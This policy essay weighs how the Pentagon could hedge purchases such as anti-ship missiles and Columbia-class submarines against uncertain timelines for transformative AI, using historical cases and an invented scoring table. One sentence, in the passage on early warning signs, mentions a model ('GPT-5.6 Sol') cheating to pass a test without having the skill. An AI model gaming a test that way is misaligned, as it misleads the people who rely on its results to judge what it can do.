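A government could cut ships, missiles or alliances because it expects AI to replace them, and then find that the AI is late. Britain made a mistake of this kind in 1957, when its defence minister, Duncan Sandys, cancelled several new aircraft because he expected missiles to soon replace piloted fighters, which air forces still fly today. Three years later Britain gave up Blue Streak, the long-range missile it was developing as a nuclear deterrent.

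The opposite mistake is to buy forces that AI makes obsolete. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, in 1937. It entered service in December 1941, six days after Japanese aircraft sank two large British warships off Malaya. American aircraft sank it in 1945. Japan could have used the steel, money and sailors for carriers, submarines or escorts.

Cutting too early is probably the worse mistake over Taiwan. A missile that the Pentagon did not order in 2028 will not be available in 2030, and a shipyard that has dismissed its welders takes years to train new ones. Allies might be even harder to win back. Cuts would also leave a period when American forces had given up the old weapons but did not yet have the new ones. Beijing could see this gap in public budget documents and would know that its chances were better before the AI arrived than after.

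Relying on obsolete forces is also dangerous, however, if China gets the new weapons early. If cheap drones can find and sink a carrier, the roughly 5,000 people on board are at risk. The risk of obsolescence is much greater for some purchases than others. A large warship ties up billions of dollars and a crew for decades, while anti-ship missiles cost a few million dollars each, take a few years to build and would remain useful with better targeting software.

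The hardest case is the Columbia class, the twelve submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles. The Navy plans for each to serve about 40 years, so some should still be on patrol in the 2080s. In the OpenAI thought experiment about AI-accelerated sensing, submarine detection in 2040 would be fifty years ahead of where it was otherwise expected to be when the class retires. Pruet and colleagues add that the United States has no organisations or experience suited to a century of progress in military science every decade.

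Yet cancelling the class because of that possibility would be reckless. The submarines it replaces entered service between 1984 and 1997 and are wearing out. If the breakthrough came late or never, the United States would have given up the part of its nuclear force that is hardest to destroy to avoid a danger that did not appear. The Navy plans to buy ten of the twelve new submarines one a year from 2026 to 2035, so Congress can reconsider the later ones as evidence about sensing comes in.

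It is hard to tell whether Washington is already making either mistake. The published defence strategies do not identify a ship, a missile order or an alliance that the Pentagon has cut because it expects transformative AI. Budgets can contain such a trade-off without labelling it, and nothing published rules one out for the Columbia class or any other programme. The nearest example is the Army, which in 2025 cancelled the M10 Booker armoured vehicle and stopped buying Humvees, partly to pay for drones and better networks. Hegseth also told it to have AI-driven command systems in its larger headquarters by 2027. But the drones and networks use existing technology, so the Army was not betting on AGI.

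### How to hedge

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that officials planning for AI hear both that it "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but that policymakers should still take precautions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he rejects any plan that needs longer than that, as well as any plan with no fallback if AI takes longer.

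An invented example shows why a hedge can beat both bets. The scores below represent how well three ways of spending the same money would help deter an invasion.

| Spending plan | AI fielded in time | AI not fielded in time | Average if the chance is 25% | Average if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything on future AI | 100 | 10 | 32.5 | 55 |
| Nearly everything on existing weapons | 50 | 60 | 57.5 | 55 |
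| Missiles, plus data links, testing and training | 85 | 55 | 62.5 | 70 |

With these scores, the mixed plan is best whenever the chance that AI is fielded in time is between 12.5 and 75 per cent, so officials who disagreed about the date by a decade could still agree on the budget. This result depends on the mixed plan doing nearly as well as the best alternative whether or not AI arrives in time. That is plausible for missiles and data links because each makes the other more useful. It would be much less plausible for a compromise that spent half the price of a carrier on ships and funded half of a research programme.

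Several measures would help on almost any AI timeline. Anti-ship missiles, dispersed bases and Taiwanese fuel stocks would be useful in 2028 without any new AI, and better AI would make the missiles more effective later. Clean data and secure connections help today's software and would let the military field later systems sooner. Repairing flaws in military networks protects them from both current and future hackers. Access to Japanese bases is essential now, and AI-guided drones would also need bases to launch from. RAND's Rideout strategy applies similar reasoning to AI companies and their infrastructure.

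Bigger changes should wait for evidence, and officials should decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

| What officials observe | What they could then change |
|---|---|
| AI completes months-long research projects, and outside experts accept the results | Build more test ranges and flexible factories |
| A new missile or drone passes realistic tests in a quarter of the usual time | Order fewer of the weapons it would replace |
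| Units install a new model and fight well with it within three months | Count on such systems in war plans |
| Trials at sea find American submarines far more often than before | Redesign or cancel later Columbia-class submarines |
| Governments agree to a long pause, or progress stalls for two years | Move money from AI-dependent projects to existing weapons |
| China gathers ferries, fuel and medical supplies near the strait | Buy whatever can arrive within months |

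The first sign is the easiest to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model can pass a test without having the skill, so outside experts should judge the results. The information may also come late, and AISI warns in its letter that companies may never release some of their strongest models. Washington could learn of major advances sooner by requiring companies to report them privately. The fourth sign would have to stay secret, because publishing it would show China where to look.

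The Pentagon needs money it can spend soon after a sign of transformative AI appears. Funding takes two years to arrive, so a discovery in early 2028 might not change what the Pentagon buys until 2030. Congress could set aside a reserve that officials may spend only after independent testers confirm that an agreed sign has appeared. Lawmakers would reasonably worry that the Pentagon might find the sign because it wanted to, which is another reason to write the test in advance.

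Keeping options open also uses resources that could go elsewhere. A missile plant with room to double its output looks wasteful in a quiet year, and a ship designed so that crews can replace its sensors and computers has less space and money for weapons. Contracts with several AI suppliers cost more to manage than a contract with one, though they would have protected a unit that was waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra. The expense is easiest to justify for whatever would take longest to rebuild. The Pentagon can cancel a software contract and sign another within months, but it would need years to reopen a closed missile plant and might never recover the trust of an ally it had abandoned.
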